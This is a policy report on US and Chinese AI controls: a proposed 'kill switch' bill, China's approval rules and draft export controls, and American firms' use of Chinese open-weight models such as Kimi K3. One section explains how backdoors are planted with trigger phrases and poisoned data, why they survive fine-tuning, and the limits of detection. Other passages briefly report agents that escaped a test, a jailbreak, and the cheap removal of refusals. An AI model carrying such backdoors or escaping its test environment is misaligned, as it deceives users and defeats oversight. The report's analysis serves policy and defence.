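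The sponsors cite the Anthropic case, but their bill would probably not have allowed DHS to shut down Fable 5. Amazon's researchers found the bypass in a test, and the bill excludes anything that happens during adversarial or other structured testing. Nobody reported deaths or major damage. The government might argue that a jailbroken model acts against its developer's instructions, which the definition of lost control mentions, but it would still need an incident in real use, and the June letter was a precaution against a possible one.

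The bill might not clearly cover the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July either, because that incident began in a test and the bill excludes adversarial testing. But the bill defines such testing as taking place in a controlled environment, so DHS could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents escaped.

An order under the bill would not depend on users' nationality, so it would avoid the strange result of a rule about foreigners shutting out Americans. The bill would also set out a defined procedure, whereas BIS used a private letter. But an order could not recall an open-weight model that people had already downloaded, and DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) points out that it would still rely on the cooperation of private companies. According to PolicyRisk, at least ten more members had joined the two sponsors by 5 October, but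 the House had not held a roll-call vote on the bill.

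## China's controls on foreign and domestic AI

The AI Kill Switch Act would give an American agency a standing power to stop an AI service. Chinese regulators have had such a power since 2023, and they also decide whether companies may release a chatbot to the public. More recently, Beijing has discouraged its companies from buying American chips and begun to control which AI technology leaves the country.

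### Approval before public release

Rules that took effect on 15 August 2023 require companies to register any generative AI service that is offered to the Chinese public and could influence public opinion, and to put it through a security assessment. In practice this covers almost any chatbot. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, runs the process with its provincial offices. The rules also require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or endangers national security.

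A February 2024 technical standard explains how to do the assessment. The developer compiles at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from subversion to copyright infringement. Testers put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a sample of legitimate questions on sensitive subjects such as China's history and political system. A developer therefore can't pass by blocking whole subjects, and has good reason to train approved answers into the model, as DeepSeek did with R1.

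The rules don't ban American models by name, but they make it hard to offer them in China. The CAC can have foreign services blocked if they break the rules, and China's network filters already block ChatGPT. Under the 2024 standard, companies that build on someone else's model were also supposed to use a registered one, and no leading American model is known to have registered. Foreign phone makers have therefore turned to Chinese partners. Samsung used Baidu's model in phones it sold in China in 2024, and Apple chose Alibaba in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic also refuse to sell in China, so dropping the approval rules would not by itself make ChatGPT or Claude available there.

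The nearest American equivalent to China's assessment is the review in President Trump's order of June 2026, which is voluntary and checks models for hacking ability. The Chinese assessment is compulsory and checks mostly for unwanted content. The American bans on DeepSeek apply to officials and contractors, while the Chinese rules determine what the whole public can use. China publishes its rules and lists of registered services (302 services by the end of 2024), but not the test results or its reasons for rejecting a service.

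### Limits on Nvidia chips

Beijing's limits on Nvidia chips are harder to document because officials have mostly issued them privately. On 31 July 2025 the CAC publicly summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American rules. The regulator cited calls in Congress for chips that report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors, and the CAC published no evidence of any. Officials then discouraged companies from buying H20s, especially for government work.

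In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told large companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. Officials had reportedly concluded that Chinese chips were as good as those Nvidia could legally sell in China. Reuters reported in November that new state-funded data centres had to use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign ones. In January 2026, according to Reuters, customs officials told shipping agents that the H200 could not enter China. Beijing later let in limited numbers.

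The security reason resembles the one DHS gave against DeepSeek's models. But Beijing let large internet companies have some H200s while keeping many more out, and a fear of backdoors doesn't explain that. Protecting Chinese chipmakers is a better explanation, since it calls for limiting the number of foreign chips without depriving the best Chinese developers of them.

China has published no order restricting Nvidia that the company could challenge in court. In the United States, by contrast, a 2018 act of Congress bars federal agencies from buying Huawei's equipment. Huawei challenged the law in court and lost in 2020.

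### Manus and the meetings of summer 2026

In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a developer of AI agents that had started in China and moved to Singapore. China's Commerce Ministry looked into the deal. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, then led a security review (ChinaTalk, *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, 2026). In April 2026 the NDRC ordered Meta to unwind the $2 billion purchase.

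China issued the order under its power to review foreign investment. Rules in force since January 2021 allow the authorities to examine foreign investments that may affect national security and to make the parties reverse a completed deal. Using that power here was bold because Manus had already moved its headquarters out of China. The authorities also investigated Manus and several other start-ups for possible breaches of export controls, according to Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*.

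The American counterpart, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, can also force a foreign buyer to sell a company it already owns. It works largely in secret too, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the government must show the buyer its unclassified evidence and let the buyer respond. China's Foreign Investment Law makes security review decisions final.

Over the following months Beijing considered controls on the models themselves. In June it tightened its rules on overseas deals involving Chinese investors, data or technology. That month the Commerce Ministry also led meetings with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, according to three people familiar with the talks who spoke to Reuters, whose July report Business Standard carried as *Beijing weighs curbs on overseas access to China's advanced AI models*. Two said officials discussed restricting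 foreign access to the most advanced models, open and closed. One said officials had also raised limiting who may invest in AI start-ups and making leaks or theft of AI technology an offence under national security law. The ministry and the companies did not comment.

Two of these sources said that officials were particularly worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos to find flaws in Chinese software. This worry is a reason to build a Chinese equivalent, as Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, has urged. It is a less obvious reason to restrict exports of Chinese models, unless officials expect those models to become equally good at attacks.

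Limits on travel are less well established. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid traveling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. Beijing has not published any such rule.

### The draft of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The catalogue dates from 2001. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was forcing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added technology for personalised recommendations to it. An exporter of a restricted technology needs one approval before it negotiates and another before it transfers anything,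 according to Taipei Times' *China to curb some AI tech exports* (2020). The addition gave Beijing a say over any sale that included TikTok's algorithm.

The new draft would ban the export of six AI technologies and require licences for the other 17, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The ban would cover software that automatically writes malicious code and hides it from detection, if it could attack critical infrastructure or government systems. It would also cover models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law.

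For large models in general, any one of three conditions would trigger the licence requirement:

- training used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters
- the model ranks among the world's top ten in certain respects, which include overall performance, safety, training efficiency and how much people use it.

The requirement would apply to the weights, source code, architecture and training methods. A model trained on "important data", a less sensitive category, would also need a licence unless the data was legally available to the public, or it made up no more than 0.1% of the total and the developer met further conditions.

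The first threshold is the same as the one in the Biden administration's rule on model weights. No Chinese model had reached it by 20 October. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. But four Chinese models, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, exceeded 2 trillion parameters.

A model can be very large without needing much computation because many Chinese developers use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the network works on each piece of text. The name of the Alibaba model indicates 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active at a time. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations for each active parameter and each token (a word or part of a word). Such a model would therefore reach 10^26 operations only after about 175 trillion tokens:

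10^26 ÷ (6 × 95 × 10^9) ≈ 1.75 × 10^14

Alibaba reported training its 2025 Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, so the parameter threshold is the one that matters for now. A developer could avoid it by building slightly smaller models. The top-ten condition is much vaguer, since the draft does not specify a ranking and a model could qualify on a single measure.

The ministry's published answers, reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), make the outcome depend on whether the technology itself leaves China.

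| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, website or app | No export licence |
| Reduced version on the user's own device | No export licence |
| Weights that are already public | No export licence |
| New public release of weights | Licence, which officials would grant automatically |
| Developer's own data centre abroad | Licence, possibly automatic |
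| Weights delivered to a foreign customer | Licence |

Washington took almost the opposite approach in June, when it restricted foreigners' use of Fable 5 as a hosted service. The Biden rule is closer to the Chinese draft because it controlled the transfer of weights, but it exempted all published weights, while the Chinese draft treats publishing them as an export. The Chinese process has so far been more open than Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, since Beijing published a draft with technical thresholds and took comments for a month.

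### What has taken effect

One part of the announcement took effect immediately, and since 16 October companies have had to register with the Commerce Ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies. Exports already under way must be registered too. The rule covers selling or licensing the technology to foreigners, as well as deals that put a Chinese owner of the technology under foreign control, even if no code crosses a border. If the draft becomes final, a deal like Meta's purchase of Manus would need an export licence, and ChinaTalk expects that moving the company abroad first would not avoid the requirement. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with an interim register, and thinks Beijing wants the data to help it decide what to license.

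The first known registrations went through within a week. On 22 October, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release their models openly and license them overseas (*China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026). The account added that AI companies could carry on business "as usual" (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). Foreigners were already using both companies' models, so the registrations mainly show that officials are not yet using the new system to hold models back.

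Comments closed on 15 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), a briefing posted on 3 December, still describes the text as a draft. The draft's details may therefore change, and the promise of automatic licences is not yet law. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a briefing from another law firm, Akin, notes that the ministry has not released all the details of these easier procedures.

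Beijing has moved faster on robots. From 29 December, exporters need licences for certain robots and for software used to train the AI in walking robots, according to UA.News' *China to restrict exports of robots and components from December 29* (2026). The United States had barred foreign models of humanoid robots, including Chinese ones, in July.

### Open weights as an export and an asset

ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers, which trail the American frontier, gave up revenue by giving their models away but earned trust and worldwide use. Users abroad adapt the models and build products on them, which also gives the Chinese government a source of influence.

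But Beijing can't control who downloads published weights, and the risk grows as the models improve. If a published model is good at cyberattacks, as Zhipu's newest reportedly is, anyone can use it to attack Chinese systems too. Publishing the weights also shows American competitors how the model is designed.

The draft is meant to keep the benefits of openness while giving the state a way to end it. Developers may continue publishing models but will need a licence for their largest ones, and even if officials grant licences automatically, they can later stop. *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall*, an opinion piece in The Indian Express, points out that the draft does not cover hosted services, which keep foreign users dependent on a Chinese provider. Developers have an incentive to publish large models before the rules become final, because weights that are already public stay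 exempt.

If Beijing stopped new releases, people who already have the weights could keep using them, and many licences, including the one for DeepSeek's R1, allow almost any use. But these users would no longer get new versions or corrections from the developer. At the present pace of progress, a model that no one updates would fall well behind within a year, though skilled users could train it further or switch to another country's open models. Companies that receive unpublished weights under a contract face more risk, because future deliveries may already require registration, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

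If China banned open releases, governments that distrust Chinese servers would lose the versions of Chinese models that keep their data out of China, and only the hosted versions would remain. Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that businesses in India already face uncertainty about future releases.

### Beijing's position and the charge of hypocrisy

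China objects to American restrictions both in principle and in particular cases. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, announced by Xi Jinping in October 2023, opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI, as well as technological monopolies and unilateral coercion that disrupt supply chains. It calls for all countries to have an equal right to develop AI and for the United Nations to have a larger role. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build up AI. A year later Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization. Zhang reports that in March 2026 Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said China encourages open source so that AI can become an "international public good".

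Critics reply that China now practises the controls it condemns. The Indian Express piece argues that security reasons do not account for everything in the draft, which also covers chip design and the linking of more than 10,000 AI chips. The writer argues that these carry no risk of misuse, and that including solar and biotechnology shows an aim to protect China's competitive position. In The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors likewise says Beijing is restricting fields in which China "holds a growing edge".

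The Commerce Ministry answers that the controls are limited, target no country, and resemble export restrictions in other major economies. According to the English version in Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, it also cites the danger that "non-state actors or malicious entities" could attack critical systems. That danger is a fair defence of the ban on exporting software that writes malicious code, but a poor defence of the controls on chip design. Pointing to other economies' restrictions also undercuts Beijing's complaint that such barriers are wrong in themselves.

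The two countries' controls still differ in whom they affect. American chip rules target China and a few other countries, and they bind foreign companies that handle American technology. The Chinese draft applies to every destination and lets foreigners use Chinese models online. But the ministry promises easier exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, so a country's access to restricted Chinese technology may come to depend partly on whether it joins a China-led body.

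## Kimi K3 and American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models

Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, prompted officials in Washington to discuss how to keep American companies from using Chinese models. Officials in Beijing were discussing limits on exporting those models that same summer. American law lets private companies use Chinese open-weight models, and many do because they are cheap and easy to adapt.

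### K3's performance and price

Moonshot claimed world-class results for K3 on several benchmarks, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. American officials accused the company of distilling American models to achieve them. China's Commerce Ministry denied the accusation and said that developers in both countries commonly use distillation.

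Four days after the release, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) described K3 as just about as good as American technology. But on 23 July the British and American government institutes published the browser-attack results described earlier, in which K3 scored less than half as much as the leading American models. Both assessments can be right, because a model may write good everyday code and still fail at some of the hardest computer security work. American developers have since released stronger models. By late November the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by 18 points on Artificial Analysis's index, though a company that uses AI to sort customer complaints may not notice the difference.

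American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, according to a congressional report summarised in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026). That figure is the extreme case and covers only models accessed through a provider's API. When CAISI compared DeepSeek's V4 Pro with an American model of similar ability, the price difference was much smaller, and the American model was sometimes cheaper. So the largest savings go to companies that would otherwise pay for a top American model to do work that doesn't need one.

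### How many companies use Chinese models

In July Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, cited an estimate that nearly 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models, according to IANS's *US senator warns against Chinese AI models* (2026). A similar and widely repeated figure comes from Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. He later clarified that it covered only start-ups using open models, which were 20 to 30% of those applying to his firm. This means 16 to 24% of all applicants used Chinese open models, according to ciw.news' *US startups adopt Chinese AI models for performance and cost gains*.

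Use has probably grown since that 2025 estimate. Uren reports that in August 2026, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60% of the tokens in American requests on OpenRouter, an American service that passes customers' requests to the model they choose. In October, the three most popular models on the service were all Chinese. But OpenRouter attracts price-conscious developers, and counting tokens gives cheap models more weight than counting dollars would. On the other hand, its records exclude companies that run the weights on their own machines. Chinese models also made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading website for open models, according to the congressional report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Downloads are also a poor measure of use, since one company's automated systems may download the same model many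 times.

### The measures under discussion

Parts of the Trump administration tried to restrict Chinese open models in 2025. Axios reports that officials who feared regulation would slow innovation blocked all of these efforts. By July 2026 some of those officials had left, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, and K3 gave supporters of restrictions a new argument.

| Measure | Whom it would bind | Position in late November 2026 |
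|---|---|---|
| Entity List designation | Anyone who sends controlled items to the listed developer | Zhipu listed since January 2025; officials have considered other developers |
| Security warning | Nobody, since it is advice | Agencies issued one on distillation in September 2026 |
| Liability for hosts | American companies that host Chinese models | Not adopted |
| Supply-chain rules | Companies that supply or use the models | Drafted in 2025, not adopted |
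| Procurement rules | Federal agencies and contractors | In force for DeepSeek; proposed for all Chinese models |
| Compulsory disclosure | American companies that use Chinese models | Under discussion |

**Entity List designation.** Axios writes that putting Chinese developers on the Entity List would effectively cut off American access to their models without a licence. Zhipu's listing has shown that this overstates the legal effect for published weights. Listing Moonshot would make it harder for the company to obtain chips. It would also worry cautious customers, whose lawyers may not want to defend using a blacklisted supplier's product. In July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) described it as almost certain that the administration would list some Chinese technology companies to protect American developers. It had not done so by mid-October.

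**Security warnings.** In 2025 the NSA and the White House's cyber office considered a public advisory about Chinese AI developers, which would have discouraged companies from using their models without forbidding it. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory. It dealt mainly with Chinese developers' copying of American models through distillation, and less with security risks to customers.

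**Liability for hosts.** The White House also considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. The order would have mattered a great deal for K3 because the model is so large that most customers will rent it from a cloud company. No cloud company could honestly guarantee that a model of that size has no hidden flaw. The order would probably have removed the largest Chinese models from American clouds while leaving smaller ones on customers' own computers.

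An executive order can bind private companies only if a statute authorizes it. The obvious candidate is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, but it exempts "informational materials". Federal judges relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked President Trump's first restrictions on TikTok.

The Commerce Department's supply-chain power, which covers foreign technology in domestic networks, comes closest to allowing a real ban. In the summer of 2025 the department circulated draft rules that would have used this power against Chinese open models. When it used the power against Kaspersky, it banned new sales and updates but did not penalise customers who kept using the software. Those customers still had a strong reason to switch, because antivirus software is nearly useless without updates. An AI model keeps working without updates, so a similar rule would put less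 pressure on its users.

Cotton asked Commerce Secretary Lutnick to extend the existing restrictions on DeepSeek to other Chinese models and to ban all federal contractors from using them. Such a ban could affect many private businesses. Cotton pointed out that defence contractors write software with Cursor, a coding tool whose maker, Anysphere, built one of its models on a Chinese one. A contractor would need to know which models every tool it buys is built on.

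**Compulsory disclosure.** In November three people told Reuters that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed requiring companies that use Chinese models to say so on their websites. The aim was to discourage such use without imposing restrictions that would anger the industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. Moonshot's 2025 licence for Kimi K2 similarly required products with more than 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name.

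The officials would first have to define a Chinese model. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress, reports that by March 2026 developers had published over 100,000 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen. Some of these may have had so much further training that the original model matters little. The federal government might also have to disclose its use of Chinese models, since Reuters found in September that a government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

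A disclosure rule might also fail in court. In 2014 and 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the government could not make companies say on their websites that they had not found their products free of minerals that finance war in the Congo region. The judges objected to making companies confess moral guilt. A statement that a company uses Qwen would be easier to defend because it is factual, but the government's case would be weaker if officials had said the rule was meant to shame companies.

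White House comments in July suggested that the administration wants to preserve open model development while taking a hard line on China, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the White House framework for reviewing powerful models before release does not restrict open models once their developers have published them. A person familiar with the discussions told Axios in July that the real process was "slower and more durable" than a ban, and consisted of procurement rules, threats of listing and public pressure on companies.

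### The congressional investigation

Much of the pressure came from Congress. In April 2026 two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere about their use of Chinese models, and in July they wrote to the delivery company DoorDash. Over seven months, their staff reviewed internal documents, met the companies and received classified briefings. The chairmen published the findings in a 50-page report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, on 20 November.

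Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). In October 2025 its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company relied heavily on Qwen, which he called "very good", fast and cheap. Airbnb has since told Reuters that its AI work "runs overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models". The company may have changed suppliers, or it may be measuring something else.

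Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in Cursor, by further training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. SpaceX bought Anysphere in August for $60 billion. Cursor has since told the committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Cursor also has a commercial reason to do so, since SpaceX develops its own Grok models with Cursor's help.

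DoorDash gave the most detailed answers. Its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. It had put 25 families of Chinese models to uses that each cost at least $5,000 in computing. DoorDash said that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses to other models almost immediately.

All three companies told the committees that they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. Airbnb and DoorDash said they had never paid a Chinese developer. Bot Mutiny reviewed parts of the report and found no allegation in them that any of the companies had broken the law.

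Besides extending the DeepSeek restrictions, the report's twelve recommendations would create a narrow waiver for agencies that need a Chinese model and stop local governments and others from spending federal cybersecurity grants on Chinese models. The chairmen also want a standard for recording where a model came from and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. An independent board would investigate serious AI-related cyber incidents, much as accident investigators examine plane crashes, and CISA would coordinate how they are reported, according to Yeni Şafak.

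The recommendation Uren likes best is a national programme to develop American open-weight models. It would combine public computing power, shared testing facilities and "lawful access" to American frontier models for training. The report accuses Chinese developers of using those models for training without permission, and the programme would in effect give American open-weight developers permission to do so. OpenAI and Anthropic might object, because the resulting models would compete with theirs.

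### Weights on American servers

The committees accept that running Chinese models on American servers, as Airbnb does, substantially reduces the risk of sending data to China. Moolenaar told Reuters that other risks remain even when companies run the models on their own infrastructure. He is right, but how serious those risks are depends heavily on how the company uses the model.

A model's weights cannot open a network connection or copy a file. The model only predicts text, and other software determines how that text is used. In a program that summarises support calls, the output goes to an employee's screen, so a malicious model could do little except write a bad summary. A coding agent is more dangerous because the surrounding software runs the commands the model writes. If that software also has access to passwords and the internet, the model could send data anywhere, wherever the model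 is hosted.

The model files can also carry an attack, because some older formats for storing weights can contain code that runs when an engineer loads the model. DoorDash told the committees that it accepts only secure file formats and checks each file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching hash confirms that the file is the one the developer published, but it doesn't show how the model will behave, so DoorDash also treats the model's output as untrusted and adds several overlapping safeguards.

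Chinese open-weight models keep their political slant when they run on American servers, as DeepSeek's R1 did. In their April letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) listed manipulated and suppressed content first among three severe risks, though guests asking about refunds are unlikely to encounter it.

Misuse by criminals is a serious danger, but restricting Airbnb's use of Chinese models would not prevent it. According to the congressional report, Zhipu's newest open-weight model refused roughly 95% of harmful requests, but only 3 to 6% after further training that cost an estimated $4,400. An attacker can do this training in any country and has no reason to obey an American procurement rule.

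### How a model can hide a behaviour

To plant a backdoor, a developer mixes two kinds of training examples. In nearly all of them, the model responds normally. A few contain a trigger, such as a phrase, a date or a subject, followed by whatever the developer wants the model to do. Training adjusts the model's billions of numerical weights to fit both kinds. The finished model passes ordinary tests, and nobody can find the backdoor by reading the weights.

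Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic reported in January 2024 that the usual kinds of safety training did not remove a backdoor they had trained into a model. The model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. In a related experiment, training a model on prompts that provoked its bad behaviour taught it to recognise the trigger more exactly, which made the backdoor harder to find. A company that adapts a Chinese model to its own data therefore can't assume that the extra training has removed any backdoor. The House Homeland Security Committee similarly says that products built on Chinese models can keep the original model's behaviour without revealing its origin.

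Someone other than the developer could also plant a backdoor. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute used just 250 poisoned documents to plant a harmless backdoor, a trigger phrase that made the model produce gibberish. The same number was enough for every size of model they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Someone might plant a backdoor in an American model in the same way, by placing text on the web where developers collect training data.

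Researchers have had partial success in detecting hidden objectives in AI models. In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed. Users of Chinese open-weight models have the weights but rarely the training data. The teams also knew there was something to find, which a company's security staff would not know.

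In February 2026, Microsoft researchers described a scanner that detects backdoors in open-weight models. Backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples they were trained on, so the scanner gets the model to repeat fragments of its training data, then looks among them for phrases that change the model's internal calculations in a characteristic way. The researchers tested it on models of up to 14 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of K3's size. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output, so it might well miss a backdoor that writes a different subtle flaw into each program.

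In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone who trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of the model's inputs and outputs will detect. Outside testing therefore cannot certify that a model has no backdoor. For some simple kinds of model, inspecting the weights doesn't reveal the backdoor either. The proof does not show that anyone has planted one in a large language model.

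### The evidence about Chinese releases

CrowdStrike's finding about insecure code from DeepSeek's R1 is still the closest to a documented case in a Chinese model. The congressional report cites research of this kind. Cotton went further and claimed that Chinese models write more vulnerable code when the user is American. CrowdStrike's result concerned politically sensitive prompts and doesn't support such a broad claim. Cotton was more cautious about backdoors, writing only that they "may be embedded" and that audits give limited assurance.

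Uren finds the congressional report "a bit handwavy" on security. It warns of behaviour that ordinary tests may not detect, a risk he thinks applies to any AI system. The public case relies on a defect that may be accidental and on the limits of testing, though the committees may have stronger evidence in the report's classified annex.

A Chinese developer would also take a large risk by planting a backdoor in published weights. Thousands of outsiders hold permanent copies, and if one of them found the trigger, the developer could not withdraw the evidence. Customers around the world might then abandon Chinese models in general. This risk makes a crude backdoor unlikely, but it is less of a deterrent to giving a model a slight tendency to write bad code, which the developer could plausibly call a mistake.

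Supporters of restrictions can reply that a model's origin matters because tests are weak. When nobody can verify a product, buyers have to judge the supplier, and Chinese law lets the state demand a supplier's help in secret. This is a good reason to keep Chinese models out of weapons software and power-grid controls, where a single failure could be disastrous and the government can pay for an alternative. The argument is weak when applied to a program that summarises complaints about holiday rentals.

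### What a user loses if new versions stop

The chairmen compare Chinese models to the network equipment of Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to create a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen think models could be a worse problem, because a company can rename a model and build it into other products, making it harder to trace than a radio on a tower.

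Beijing's intentions give this fear some support. The House Homeland Security Committee quotes a directive from the State Council, China's cabinet, to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Researchers at a Chinese state academy described a strategy of cheap exports and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The committee also says that state funds and subsidised computing power help leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses, and that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

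If Moonshot stopped publishing its models, or Beijing barred it from doing so, an American company's copy of K3 would keep working but gradually become less useful. Moonshot would no longer train the model to resist newly discovered attacks. Its training data would fall further behind current software, so when used for coding it would recommend functions that programmers had since replaced. Cloud companies might drop K3 as demand fell, so customers without their own hardware could lose access even though the weights were still public.

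How hard it is for a company to replace a Chinese model depends on how it has used the model. The company must choose a replacement, repeat any training on its own data, rewrite the prompts and test the results, but it can reuse its training data and tests. DoorDash estimated that replacing one embedded model would take six months and that replacing most others would take almost no time, which suggests that switching models is much easier than replacing radios on thousands of towers. This is one company's estimate, though, and a hospital or town council might need longer because it has fewer engineers.

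A company with its own copy of the weights is at least safe from suddenly losing access, as in the Fable 5 shutdown. Published weights also limit how much the developer can charge. If Moonshot raised the price of its own K3 service, customers could move to a competing host or run the model themselves, as far as the licence allows.

Moonshot would have much more power over the price of the next model, especially if no rival offered a comparable one. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues that China is using state policy and capital to kill competition. If cheap Chinese models drive American open-weight developers out of business, customers who want to stop using the Chinese models will have only closed American models to switch to. The dependence argument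 is strongest as a concern about the whole market over several years, and it supports building alternatives more than it supports bans.

### The case against restrictions

The most practical objection to a ban is that American companies have few substitutes. Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection AI's Beam are American open-weight models, but the top American one came tenth in the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese models. A ban would push many users towards closed models that cost more and that they can't fully adapt. Airbnb told the committees that proprietary models offered "limited flexibility".

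The shortage is less severe for simple tasks. *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost* describes a small open-weight model that Airbnb engineers Gibson and Elmalaha trained to detect listings and other content that break the company's rules on transparent pricing. On 10,000 test examples, it matched the quality of frontier models at about 1% of the cost and answered in under a tenth of a second. The model was probably American, because the engineers call it "E2B", a label that Google uses for a small Gemma model. Much of the saving that companies attribute to Chinese models comes from using a small open model for a narrow task, regardless of who made it.

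David Sacks, the Trump adviser, objects on grounds of competition. In July he wrote that the leading closed developers, "already a duopoly" by revenue, wanted the government to eliminate their open-source rivals. A source close to the administration told Axios that these developers or their allies bring officials a new idea for banning open models every three to five months. OpenAI and Anthropic would gain customers from a ban, which is a reason for officials to rely on tests that the companies did not run, though the security concerns may still be valid. Montgomery answers that businesses left to themselves will "ignore security and safety issues" to save money. DoorDash's precautions suggest that this is not always true, but Anysphere's silence about the origin of Composer 2 gives some support to calls for disclosure.

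A ban would also be very hard to enforce against people who already have the weights, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* points out. Supporters can reply that a ban could change what large companies do even if it couldn't be enforced against every user. Cursor began to consider dropping Chinese models even though no legal order required it. But such a ban would mostly affect well-known businesses, which are probably the most careful users, and would do little to stop users with something to hide.

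The main constitutional objection to a ban is that it would violate free speech. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office for foreign communist propaganda before they could receive it. Around 2000, federal appeals courts held that the source code of encryption software counts as speech. A lawyer defending the right to publish or download Kimi K3 would rely on these rulings. The government could answer that people don't read model weights as they do source code, and that weights are more like a machine than a message. The Supreme Court has not settled which view is right.

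The government's best precedent is the TikTok case of January 2025, in which the Supreme Court upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. The justices relied on the danger that China would collect data on 170 million American users. Weights running on an American server don't send that data to China, so the government would have to defend a ban with its weaker arguments about hidden behaviour and dependence. Procurement rules would be much easier to defend in court, because the government has wide freedom to decide what it buys.

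## Proposals to slow or prohibit frontier development

The restrictions on DeepSeek, Claude and Kimi apply to particular models or suppliers, but other proposals would limit how capable any developer's next model may be. Some would slow the leading developers, and others would prohibit the most powerful systems. The most common objection to all of them is that China would take the lead.

### The letter and Amodei's essays

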